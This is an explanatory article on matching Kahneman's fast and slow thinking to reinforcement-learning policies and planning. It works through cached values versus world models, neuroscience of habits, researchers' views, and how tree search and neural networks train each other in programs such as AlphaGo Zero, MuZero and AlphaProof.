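# System 1 and System 2 as reinforcement-learning policies and planning

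## What are System 1, System 2, a policy and a planner?

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two modes of human thinking. System 1 thinking is automatic, fast and nearly effortless, such as reading a word on a billboard. System 2 thinking takes effort, attention and working memory, such as filling out a tax form. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed the names in 2000, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized them in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Theories that divide thinking this way are called dual-process theories.

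Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent (a program, a robot or, in models of behaviour, an animal) can learn from rewards which actions to take. An agent can act from a policy, a function that turns the situation directly into an action, or it can plan by forecasting where the possible actions would lead and comparing the results. Many researchers match System 1 to a trained policy and System 2 to planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a version of this mapping in which the fast system looks up stored values and the slow one plans with a causal model of the environment. Engineers define policies and planning exactly, while Kahneman explained System 1 and System 2 mostly by example.

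### Kahneman's two systems

Kahneman's standard illustration is a pair of arithmetic problems. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically. For 27 × 14, the example he gave in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Kahneman*, only the procedure comes to mind. The person has to multiply 27 by 4, remember the 108, multiply 27 by 10 and add the two results to get 378. His book uses 17 × 24 instead. In *Of 2 Minds*, the magazine printing of the book's first chapter, Kahneman observes that part of the response to this problem is fast too. Readers see at once that it is a multiplication and that 123 and 12,609 are both implausible answers, but they cannot rule out 568 without working on the problem (the answer is 408). Kahneman (2012), in *Two Systems in the Mind*, describes 2 + 2 = 4 as something that happens to you and 17 × 24 = 408 as something you have to do.

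Popular accounts also contrast the systems as emotional and logical, or as unconscious and conscious. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, called effort the most useful indication of which system a process belongs to. The capacity for mental effort is limited, so effortful activities disrupt one another, whereas an effortless activity can run alongside something else with little loss. For example, a driver can chat on an empty highway but should not calculate 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic.

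Psychologists can test whether a task needs attention with a dual-task experiment. They add a second demand, such as keeping several digits in mind, and see whether performance on the main task suffers. If it does, the main task needed attention. Effort also has physical signs. According to Kahneman, a person's heart speeds up and the area of their pupils grows by about half during a hard multiplication.

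Both systems are active whenever a person is awake, but System 2 mostly just accepts what System 1 supplies. A puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick shows how little it can check. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total, paying $1 more for the bat, and the reader has to work out the price of the ball. Nearly everybody's first thought is 10 cents, but the correct price is 5 cents. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students answered incorrectly. He thought it safe to predict that people would make even more errors while holding a list of words in memory.

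Kahneman's System 1 includes turning the head towards a sudden sound, which is innate, as well as learned abilities such as reading, knowing the capital of France and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. When Fridman called the fast system instinctive, Kahneman replied that people have to learn to drive, and that driving is not automatic at first. Practice can therefore move an activity from System 2 to System 1. Kahneman's examples of System 2 include bracing for the starter's gun, counting the letter *a* on a page, comparing two washing machines and checking a logical argument. These varied activities all need attention and go wrong when attention wanders.

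Kahneman warned repeatedly against taking the word "system" literally. In the interview he called it misleading but useful, and said that System 1 is easier to think of as "a family of activities". In the book he calls the systems "fictitious characters" and says that neither is located in a single part of the brain. He meant the sentence "System 2 calculates products" to describe mental arithmetic, not explain it. The sentence is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, is associated with dilated pupils and should not be done while turning left in a car. He kept the names because people follow a sentence about an agent more easily than one about an abstraction. He also did not insist on a sharp border between the systems, since he saw the ease with which a thought comes to mind as a continuum.

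Kahneman's terms classify mental activities by how they feel and what disrupts them, but don't specify the underlying computation. Policies and planners are candidates for that computation.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, which is the information it has about its situation when choosing what to do. It takes an action *a*, then receives a reward *r*, a number that measures how good the immediate result is, and moves to a new state *s′*. Its objective is to maximize total reward over the long run, which can mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later.

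A **policy** is the agent's way of choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. If π(left|fork) = 0.9, an agent at the fork goes left nine times in ten. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

A **value** is a forecast of total reward. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = the expected sum of all future rewards, if the agent takes *a* in *s* and then follows its policy.

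Many versions give less weight to later rewards, but the example below does not need this. In chess, giving up a queen loses material immediately but can still have a high value if it leads to checkmate. An agent with accurate values for the best available play only has to take the action with the highest Q in each state. When the agent has stored these values from past experience and just retrieves them, they are called **cached values**.

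A **world model** is the agent's means of predicting which state and reward will follow an action. A street map can serve as one, and so can the rules of a game. Some models give every possible outcome with its probability, P(s′|s, a), while others only generate one sample outcome at a time. With a model the agent can work Q out instead of remembering it:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × [reward on the way to s′ + highest Q available in s′]

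The sum covers every possible next state s′. For each one, the planner adds the reward for getting there to the value of the best action available there, then multiplies the total by the probability of ending up there. The values in s′ come from the same formula, so the planner repeats the calculation one step further ahead along each possible future until that future ends or the planner stops and substitutes an estimate.

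A **planner**, in the sense used for this mapping, does this from the current state just before it acts. This is called decision-time planning, and its best-known form is tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves. The search can take a lot of computation. With two options per step, there are 1,024 possible ten-step sequences, but with thirty there are about 590 trillion.

A planner also takes an action in each state, so by the definition above it has a policy too, which could in principle be written down as π(a|s). When people match System 1 to "a policy", they mean specifically a trained function that outputs an action in one quick pass. The function may be a table with an entry for each state or a neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Both count as lookup here because neither computes what would happen next.

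### The spoiled food

Suppose two agents start every day at a fork. The left path leads to food worth 10 and the right path to food worth 6. One agent has walked both paths many times and cached two numbers, Q(fork, left) = 10 and Q(fork, right) = 6. The other has a world model that records which food each path leads to and how much each food is worth. Both go left every day, so an observer could not tell them apart.

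Then the food on the left spoils, and its value drops to 0. Both agents are told before they set out. The planner changes one entry in its model, compares 0 with 6 and goes right that same day.

The cached agent has nowhere to put the news. All it holds about the left path is the number 10, and nothing in that number records that it came from food, let alone from this food. The number changes only when the agent walks the path and collects a reward, according to the rule

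Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

Here *r* − Q is the prediction error, the difference between the actual and expected reward. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference each experience closes. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 0, every trip to the left reduces the stored value by a tenth. It falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and, after the fifth trip, 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9. The value is now below 6, so the agent goes right on the sixth day. Its five trips to the left earned 30 less than five trips to the right would have.

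**Model-free learning** means learning values or a policy from experienced rewards in this way, without a world model. **Model-based control** means choosing actions by using a model to work out their consequences. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) describes the difference as a trade-off. The model-free system needs little computation because it caches values, but it cannot adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences. The model-based system needs more computation but can adjust immediately. The change need not involve a reward. In one of the paper's scenarios, a shortcut opens after a commuter has taken the same route home for some time. A planner only has to add a road to the map, but a commuter with a strong enough habit may miss the shortcut.

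The figure of five depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.5 one bad trip would be enough, and with 0.01 it would take 51. Slower learning can still be better, because it averages the cached value over more trips and so reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the food on the left is missing one day in ten. The left path is then worth 9 a day on average and remains the better choice. But an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 drops its estimate from about 10 to about 5 on the first empty day and switches to the right path. If it always takes the path with the higher stored value, it never goes back to correct its estimate.

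The agent also switches less abruptly if it does not always choose the action with the higher value. Kool and colleagues use softmax, a standard rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where β controls how strongly the agent favours the better option. With β = 1, the agent goes left 98% of the time before the food spoils and still goes left 48% of the time after five bad trips.

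The cached agent adapts even more slowly when the food is more than one choice away. Suppose the left path leads to a shed and the food is behind the shed's door. The agent now stores one value for turning left and another for opening the door, both 10. The first time the shed is empty, only the door's value falls, to 9. Turning left yields no food itself, so each trip moves its value a tenth of the way toward the door's current value. It stays at 10 on the first trip, drops to 9.9 on the second, and takes fourteen trips to fall below 6. The model-free algorithm that Kool and colleagues describe speeds this up with an eligibility trace, a record of recent choices that lets part of the error at the door also correct the value of the turn that led there. If the whole error is passed back, the value of turning left again falls below 6 in five trips.

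The planner's advantage also depends on hearing that the food has spoiled and on the report being true. Without a report, the planner has to find the spoiled food itself, as the cached agent does. If the report is false, the planner goes right and loses 4 a day, while the cached agent keeps going left to the good food. If the report is uncertain, the planner can weigh the left path by the probability *p* that the food has spoiled. That path is then worth 10 × (1 − p), so the planner should switch once *p* exceeds 0.4. The planner also has to work out its choice every time. This takes almost no work at a single fork, but the work grows with each turn beyond it, while the cached agent still compares only two numbers.

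### Lookup or computation, with or without a model

The two agents in the spoiled-food example differ in two ways. One looks up its action and learned without a model, while the other computes its action and has a model. Kool and colleagues combine the same two differences. Their fast system is a lookup table built by trial and error, and their slow system plans in a causal model. But how an agent chooses an action is separate from how it learned what it has stored. An agent can look up or compute its action, and in either case it can have learned with or without a model.

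| | Learning used no world model | Learning used a world model |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent looks up its action** | It walked both paths many times and cached their values. | It copied the choices of a planner that had a map. |
| **The agent computes its action at decision time** | It learned from experience how good various places are, and now uses a map to see which path leads where. | It learned a map and searches it afresh at every fork. |

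The top right of the table causes most of the confusion. A planner with a good map can work out the best turn at thousands of forks, and an engineer can then train a neural network to give the same answers. Training a fast network to reproduce the output of a slower process is called distillation, and some game-playing programs depend on it. The trained network contains no explicit map and makes no forecasts when it acts; it receives a fork and returns an answer such as "left". Judged by speed and effort, it belongs with System 1. But the quality of its choices comes from the planner's world model, and it can choose well at forks no agent has ever visited.

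Copying a policy from a planner does not make it flexible. When the food spoils, the copied policy keeps turning left, even after five trips, because it stores no value that the missing reward could lower. It changes only if the planner computes a new answer and someone retrains the network.

Another kind of agent, such as one built on the Dyna architecture from 1990, keeps both a table of cached values and a world model. Between trips, it simulates walks in the model and applies the ordinary update rule to the imagined rewards. When it learns that the food has spoiled, it updates the model, and five simulated trips lower the cached value of the left path to 5.9 before it leaves home. At the fork, it looks up the two cached values and goes right on the first day, as the planner does.

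An immediate switch is therefore good evidence that a world model played some part, but weak evidence that the agent planned at the moment of choice. To test for planning at that moment, an experimenter would have to leave no time for rehearsal between the news and the choice, or measure how long the choice takes and whether a second task disturbs it. Kahneman used those last two signs to recognise System 2. His criterion of effort therefore helps to show whether a person computes an answer on the spot, but is little help in telling whether a world model shaped the answers that come without effort.

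Kahneman wrote that System 2 comes into play when an event violates "the model of the world that System 1 maintains", such as a lamp jumping or a cat barking. In his account, then, an automatic process can use a world model, which would be a contradiction if System 1 were defined as model-free.

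## Who matched the two systems to policies and planning, and on what grounds?

Two groups of researchers matched fast and slow thinking to kinds of computation, for different reasons. Neuroscientists wanted to explain why animals and people sometimes act out of habit and sometimes to reach a goal. They matched habit to model-free learning and goal-directed action to model-based control. AI researchers wanted to describe what neural networks could and could not yet do. They matched System 1 to trained networks and System 2 to whatever they thought the networks lacked. Some thought this was planning, and others thought it was reasoning in general or manipulating symbols.

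### Habits and goal-directed actions

The neuroscientists' version began with a dispute about how rats learn mazes. Rats make fewer wrong turns with practice, and stimulus-response theorists held that this was because practice strengthens a connection between what the rat senses and what it does. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map. As Dolan and Dayan recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), rats that had explored a maze without any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they must have already learned the layout. Rats also paused at junctions and looked back and forth, but did so less as they gained experience. Researchers took this as a sign that searching a map had given way to something more automatic.

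Later experimenters moved from mazes to simpler tasks such as pressing a lever, and defined the two kinds of behaviour more strictly. An action is goal-directed if the animal knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome now. A habit is an action that past rewards have reinforced, and the animal performs it whether or not it still wants the outcome. To distinguish the two, the experimenter uses a devaluation test, which makes the food unpalatable and then measures whether the animal keeps pressing the lever while no food arrives. Lever pressing starts out goal-directed and can become habitual after long training.

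Reinforcement learning supplied an algorithm for each kind of behaviour, and Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 how the two might compete for control. In Dolan and Dayan's account, a goal-directed animal behaves like the planner in the spoiled-food example, and an animal with a habit behaves like the cached agent. The pairing also explains why deliberation is tiring, since a tree of future states soon grows too large for attention and working memory.

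Kahneman also recognised System 2 by its effort, so this part of the account connects habits and goals to his two systems most directly. But Dolan and Dayan did not equate all these distinctions. Citing Stanovich and West, they wrote that researchers had distinguished reflective from reflexive choice in "many, slightly different, and only partly compatible, ways". They described model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum, and doubted that "model-based", "goal-directed" and "declarative" mean quite the same thing. Other neuroscientists were less cautious. *Of goals and habits*, a paper on age differences in decision-making, cites Kahneman among the theorists of habitual and goal-directed control and uses "habitual" and "model-free" as synonyms.

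Even the pairing of habit with model-free learning was an assumption for some years. Researchers measured goal-directed behaviour with the devaluation test and model-based control with a different task, in which people make two choices in a row to win money. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, pointed out that nobody had directly checked whether the same people score high on both. They gave both tasks to 18 healthy men and found a positive correlation between the two measures. After exclusions, at most 14 men had usable results on both tasks, so the finding supports the pairing only weakly.

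### Trained networks and what they lacked

The most literal versions of the mapping come from researchers who combined a fast and a slow component in one program. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber used a neural network as the fast part and a tree search as the slow part. *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making* (2020) cites a 2019 paper by Wu and co-authors whose title joins a "fast thinking policy-like model" to a "slow thinking planner-like model". Yann LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine has a reactive mode and a planning mode, which he compared to Kahneman's two systems.

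Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (DL, the training of many-layered neural networks), made a broader comparison in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a 2019 lecture to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He described System 1 as intuitive, fast, unconscious, non-linguistic and habitual, and labelled it "Current DL". He described System 2 as slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic, listed planning and reasoning among its functions, and labelled it "Future DL".

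Bengio based the match on how neural networks performed at the time, which was well in situations like those in their training data and badly in others. He wanted them to handle unfamiliar situations too. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) retells his example of a driver who can chat while crossing a familiar neighbourhood but has to concentrate on signs and maps in a new one.

Bengio's System 1 covers more than policies. According to his abstract for the lecture, deep learning had so far concentrated on learning from fixed datasets, mostly for perception. A network that labels photographs answers in one quick pass, but it does not learn from rewards how to act. His System 2 also covers more than planning, since it includes writing programs and working out causes. It even includes a policy, because Bengio treated attention, the selection of a few things to think about next, as an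 internal action that a network has to learn to take well.

Bengio expected neural networks with new designs and training methods to do System 2 reasoning, and pointed out that the brain reasons using only neurons. He did not want to return to symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules, because he argued that such rules do not scale and cope poorly with uncertainty.

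Booch, Rossi and their colleagues, most of them at IBM, preferred to combine the two approaches. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), they drew "a very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and methods based on logic, search, optimization and planning. They likened machine learning to System 1 because both build imprecise and sometimes biased models from what they sense. They likened the other methods to System 2 because those methods solve complex problems with explicit knowledge and symbols. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning and games, makes nearly the same match, pairing learning with System 1, and planning and symbolic methods with System 2.

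Booch and colleagues' second category includes more than planners. A program that proves theorems by applying rules of logic also belongs there, even if it never chooses an action in the world or predicts a reward. The paper also noted that human System 1 has a basic grasp of causes and common sense, both of which machine learning then lacked. It was a research proposal, with no experiment to test the parallel, and it left open whether machines should have two sets of capabilities or more.

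The well-known paper *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019), by Matthew Botvinick and colleagues, does not belong to this literature because it is about how quickly an agent learns, not how long it takes to decide. "Slow" refers to learning that needs a great many experiences, and "fast" to learning a new task from a few. An agent that needed millions of games to learn a policy but then chose each move in a millisecond would be slow in Botvinick's sense and fast in Kahneman's.

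### What Kahneman said about AI

Kahneman himself commented on the comparison several times. In January 2017, less than a year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he told an audience that Go is "a game of intuition" and that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. He stressed that this was "not System 2", which he thought much easier to program (Leaf, *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*, 2017).

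That describes only part of AlphaGo. Its trained networks proposed moves and evaluated positions, but it also ran a tree search before each move, and the mapping assigns tree search to System 2. Kahneman may have left out the search because computers had been doing that for decades. The networks were new, and they did what he admired in chess masters, to whom strong moves come to mind without effort.

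He was more specific in January 2020, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that deep learning is "more like a system one product than like a system two product", since it matches patterns and anticipates what will happen. He said it could not reason and had no causality and no way to represent meaning. He was describing the networks of that time, before language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their inability to reason separated those networks from System 2, but their lack of causality and meaning also separated them from human System 1, which he said has a model of the world.

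Later that year Kahneman appeared with Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton at the AI conference AAAI. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, report that he contradicted Bengio's description of System 1 as non-linguistic, saying that "System 1 certainly knows language". He agreed with the symbolic camp that System 2 probably manipulates symbols, and said deep learning needs a symbolic layer on top. He also said he preferred the terms "implicit" and "explicit" to System 1 and System 2.

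Kahneman made his fullest objection in a talk called "System 1 is not non-symbolic", given on 23 December 2020 at *AI Debate 2*, an online event moderated by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He said that any non-symbolic activity belongs to System 1, but that System 1 is too rich to be described as only non-symbolic. In the transcript published by HackerNoon, he says its basic component is a representation of the world that allows "something that resembles the simulation of the world". He argued that people automatically register some events as normal and others as surprising, and that surprise depends on what would have been normal. He concluded that common sense, causality and much thinking about what might have happened belong to System 1. The blogger gigasquid, in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, took his point to be that human System 1 covers much more than its AI counterpart.

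These remarks seem to conflict with what Kahneman had told Fridman eleven months earlier, when he said that System 2 can imagine futures and things that have not happened. One way to reconcile the two, though Kahneman did not put it this way himself, is to distinguish having a world model from using it deliberately. A person who hears a glass fall expects a crash without trying to, but when planning a journey has to call up one route after another and compare them. On this reading, both systems draw on a world model, and only the deliberate comparison resembles decision-time planning.

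At the same debate, he also said that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been", as quoted in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022). On a podcast with Rossi, CERN's *Fast and slow AI*, he said that he found it hard to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans are essential, so his reservation was not about what machines could achieve.

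### The correspondences, property by property

The three main versions of the mapping are based on overlapping properties. The entries for Bengio combine his lecture with *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), a paper he wrote with Anirudh Goyal.

| Property | Dolan and Dayan: habit and goal-directed action | Bengio: current and future deep learning | Booch and colleagues: machine learning and symbolic methods |
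|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Memory replaces the long computation that planning needs. | System 1 can respond in about a tenth of a second; System 2 typically takes seconds. | System 1 answers simple questions fast; System 2 works slowly on complex ones. |
| **Effort** | Habits are automatic; planning loads attention and working memory. | System 1 works unconsciously and in parallel; System 2 works consciously, one thought after another. | System 2 needs full attention, so a person can do only one complex task at a time. |
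| **Flexibility** | A planner adapts at once to a change in an outcome's worth; a habit needs new experience. | System 2 copes with unfamiliar situations. | System 2 handles new and difficult problems. |
| **Origin in practice** | Goal-directed behaviour can become habitual with long training. | System 1 includes habits, but a new rule may return some of the work to System 2. | System 2 builds up solved examples that System 1 can later use. |
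| **Openness to inspection** | Planning represents outcomes explicitly; whether a person can report them is a separate matter. | People can usually put System 2 thinking into words, but not System 1 thinking. | System 1's answers usually come without an explanation. |

Most of these entries describe people, and not all of them apply to machines. The times of a tenth of a second and several seconds, for example, are human ones. On a computer, a short search with a small model can finish before a single pass through a very large network, so it is more useful to compare answering in one pass with working through several possibilities. Booch and colleagues also asked whether the sequential nature of System 2 is "a bug or a feature", since a computer can explore many branches of a search in parallel.

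In all three versions, practice can make a deliberate activity automatic, but the mechanism differs. In the simplest neuroscientific account, the model-free system learns from the same rewards while the planner controls behavior, and takes over once its cached values are reliable. In Booch and colleagues' account, System 1 learns from the solutions System 2 has worked out, which is closer to distillation. Dolan and Dayan also allow for an intermediate arrangement like Dyna, in which the planner trains the habit system with simulated experience.

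Openness to inspection is the weakest of the five. A planner can list the sequences of actions it considered and the score it gave each one, which a network that outputs only an action cannot do. But in programs like AlphaGo, a neural network supplies many of those scores, and the list does not explain why the network rated one position above another. Goyal and Bengio describe a similar limit in human deliberation. They compare conscious thought to the tip of an iceberg because it relies heavily on unconscious processing that people cannot put into words.

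## How do a fast policy and a slow search improve each other in game-playing programs?

Programs that play Go, chess and Hex implement the fast policy (System 1) and the slow search (System 2) as separate components. The policy is a neural network that turns a position into a move in one pass, while the search looks ahead through a tree of possible moves before the program commits to one. Researchers can switch off either component and measure how much weaker the program gets. In the best-known programs, the two also improve each other. The search finds better moves than the network does alone, the network learns to imitate those moves, and the improved network guides the next search.

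### Monte Carlo tree search

The search in these programs is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that begin with it, because checking every continuation would take too long. In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to join their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. On a 9 × 9 board, there are about 40 million ways to play just the first four moves.

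The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move it stores *n*, the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and *r*, the number of those that the player making the move went on to win. In the version that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used for Hex, each simulation has four steps:

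1. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays the game to the end from there, choosing moves at random.
4. It goes back along its path through the tree and updates *n* and *r* for every move on it.

After 10,000 simulations the program plays the move it has tried most often. One random game is poor evidence about a move, but an average over hundreds is much better. Later simulations concentrate on the moves that have done well so far.

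The score in the first step is

score = r/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where *N* is the number of simulations that have reached the position. The first part is the move's win rate so far. The second part is larger for moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets how much this counts. Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, of which move A won 48 out of 80 and move B won 10 out of 20. With *c* = 0.25, the value Anthony and colleagues used for plain search, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.62, so the next simulation tries A again. With *c* = 1, B would lead by 0.98 to 0.84.

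This is decision-time planning, with the rules of the game as the world model. But plain tree search learns nothing lasting, so the program repeats the same work when a similar position comes up in another game.

### Expert Iteration

Expert Iteration, a method developed by Anthony and colleagues, trains a neural network on the results of the search. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In their account of human learning, players use intuition to choose which lines to analyse, and repeated analysis improves their intuition.

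They began by training networks to imitate plain search on 100,000 Hex positions. They tried two training targets, the move the search chose and the share of simulations it gave to each move. Suppose the search spent 5,100 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,700 on another. The first target counts the less-searched move as wrong, while the other assigns the two moves probabilities of 0.51 and 0.47. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on shares had learned which mistakes did little harm, and it was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

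The researchers then added three more batches of 100,000 positions from games the network had played. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. With a single pass per move, it matched a search that simulated 10,000 games per move. Training a network on a search in this way is distillation, shown in the top right of the earlier table.

Next they put the network inside the search by adding a bonus to the score of each move:

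score = r/n + c × √(ln N / n) + w × π(a|s) / (n + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives the move, and *w* is a weight set to 100. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, its bonus is 50 before any visit, 0.5 after 99 visits and 0.05 after 999. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so at first the network's probabilities almost entirely determine which moves the search explores. After a thousand visits, a difference of a few percentage points in win rate matters more than the bonus.

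The formula also lets the search explore unlikely moves. The search tries every move at the root at least once. A move with a network probability of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.5 after its first visit, the same as the favourite has after 99 visits. The search may not return to the unlikely move for a long time if it does badly on that visit, but will return sooner if it does well, because its win rate will be higher. Anthony and colleagues compare this to players correcting a mistaken intuition by looking ahead.

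The guided search won 97% of games against plain search. A reviewer of the paper for NIPS 2017 objected that both sides ran the same number of simulations, although simulations that use a network take longer. According to the published paper, the network made the search about twice as slow, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain search. Giving plain search the extra time would therefore have closed little of the gap.

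With the network guiding the search, the program can repeat the whole cycle:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how it divided its simulations.
3. The apprentice trains on those records.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the expert.

The apprentice can learn from the expert only to the extent that the expert's moves are better than the apprentice's own, and the expert improves only if the apprentice generalizes what it has learned to positions the expert has not searched. Anthony and colleagues found that later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

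"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" also compares Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a model-free algorithm that makes a network's moves more likely when they lead to wins. Starting from the same network, Expert Iteration produced stronger policies faster, and its progress varied little between five training runs. The paper attributes some of this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from adapting too closely to one opponent.

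The finished program also had a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search relied less on random games. It won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a past champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. MoHex had a hand-written theorem prover for ruling out bad moves, while the new program started with only the rules. A newer version, MoHex 2.0, was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, but the researchers could not obtain it for a match.

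### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaProof

DeepMind independently developed the same cycle. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training it took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own program.

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search gives each move the same kind of bonus as in Hex, proportional to the network's probability for that move divided by 1 + *n*. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program uses the network's estimate instead of playing the game to the end. After each game, training pushes the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimate towards the actual result.

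A search of 1,600 simulations takes about 0.4 seconds and runs the network up to 1,600 times. The slow search therefore consists largely of running the fast network repeatedly, along with applying the rules of Go and recording the results.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, the first version won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero won 28 games against the champion chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, according to the blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017).

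All these programs received the rules, so they could compute exactly what each move would do. Another of the NIPS reviewers saw this need for a model as a drawback of Expert Iteration compared with model-free learning. DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), removed the need to supply the rules by learning its own world model and searching in that. The model predicts only what the search needs, namely the reward, the value and the likely next moves, and not what the next board or screen will look like.

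Later researchers extended MuZero to games with chance events, to large sets of possible actions and to learning from recorded data, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). DeepMind also applied the cycle to mathematics with AlphaProof, which treats a proof as something like a one-player game. A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

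Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps and trains the language model on every proof that the Lean proof checker verifies. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025, when the result was no longer the state of the art.

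AlphaProof can learn from experience while it is still thinking about a problem. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took minutes for one problem and up to three days for others. During those days, AlphaProof searched for proofs, but it also generated variations of the contest problem, proved what it could and trained its language model on the proofs until it solved the original. The simple mapping of System 1 to a fixed policy and System 2 to a planner with fixed knowledge doesn't account for a policy that changes while the program works on a single problem.

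### What does the search contribute?

AlphaGo Zero's strength depends heavily on search during play. After 40 days of training, a larger version reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Its rating was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

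Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's method, with 400 simulations per move and with none. They also trained their own network on the evaluations of Stockfish 16, which uses search.

| Program | Elo of the network alone | Elo with search | Difference |
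|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo Zero (Go)** | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| **AlphaZero (chess)** | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| **Leela Chess Zero** | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| **Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish as its teacher** | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

The ratings in the three chess rows come from one tournament, so they can be compared with each other but not with the Go ratings. Even very shallow planning helps. Leela reached a rating of 2,418 when it tried each legal move and compared its network's estimates of the resulting positions, 126 points higher than when it played the move its network chose directly.

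These figures measure only what search adds during play to networks that had already learned from search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated search's contributions to training and to play. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robots and 9 × 9 Go. They scored the variants on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

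With only one step of lookahead in training and no search at test time, the median score was 46.7%. Using search to decide what the network should imitate raised it to 68.5%, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Doing both gave 90.3%, still without any search at test time. Search at test time therefore added less than ten points, and it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. On most of these tasks, search was more useful for training the network than for choosing actions at test time.

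Hamrick and colleagues also found that search works badly without a good policy to guide it. They replaced MuZero's search with one that expands every action at each level in turn, and performance collapsed even when the agent had a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent used five simulations to look at each of the five actions once and picked the one with the highest estimated value, but it did much worse this way than by following its network alone. The estimates were probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely took, and the new search examined those actions as often as any others.

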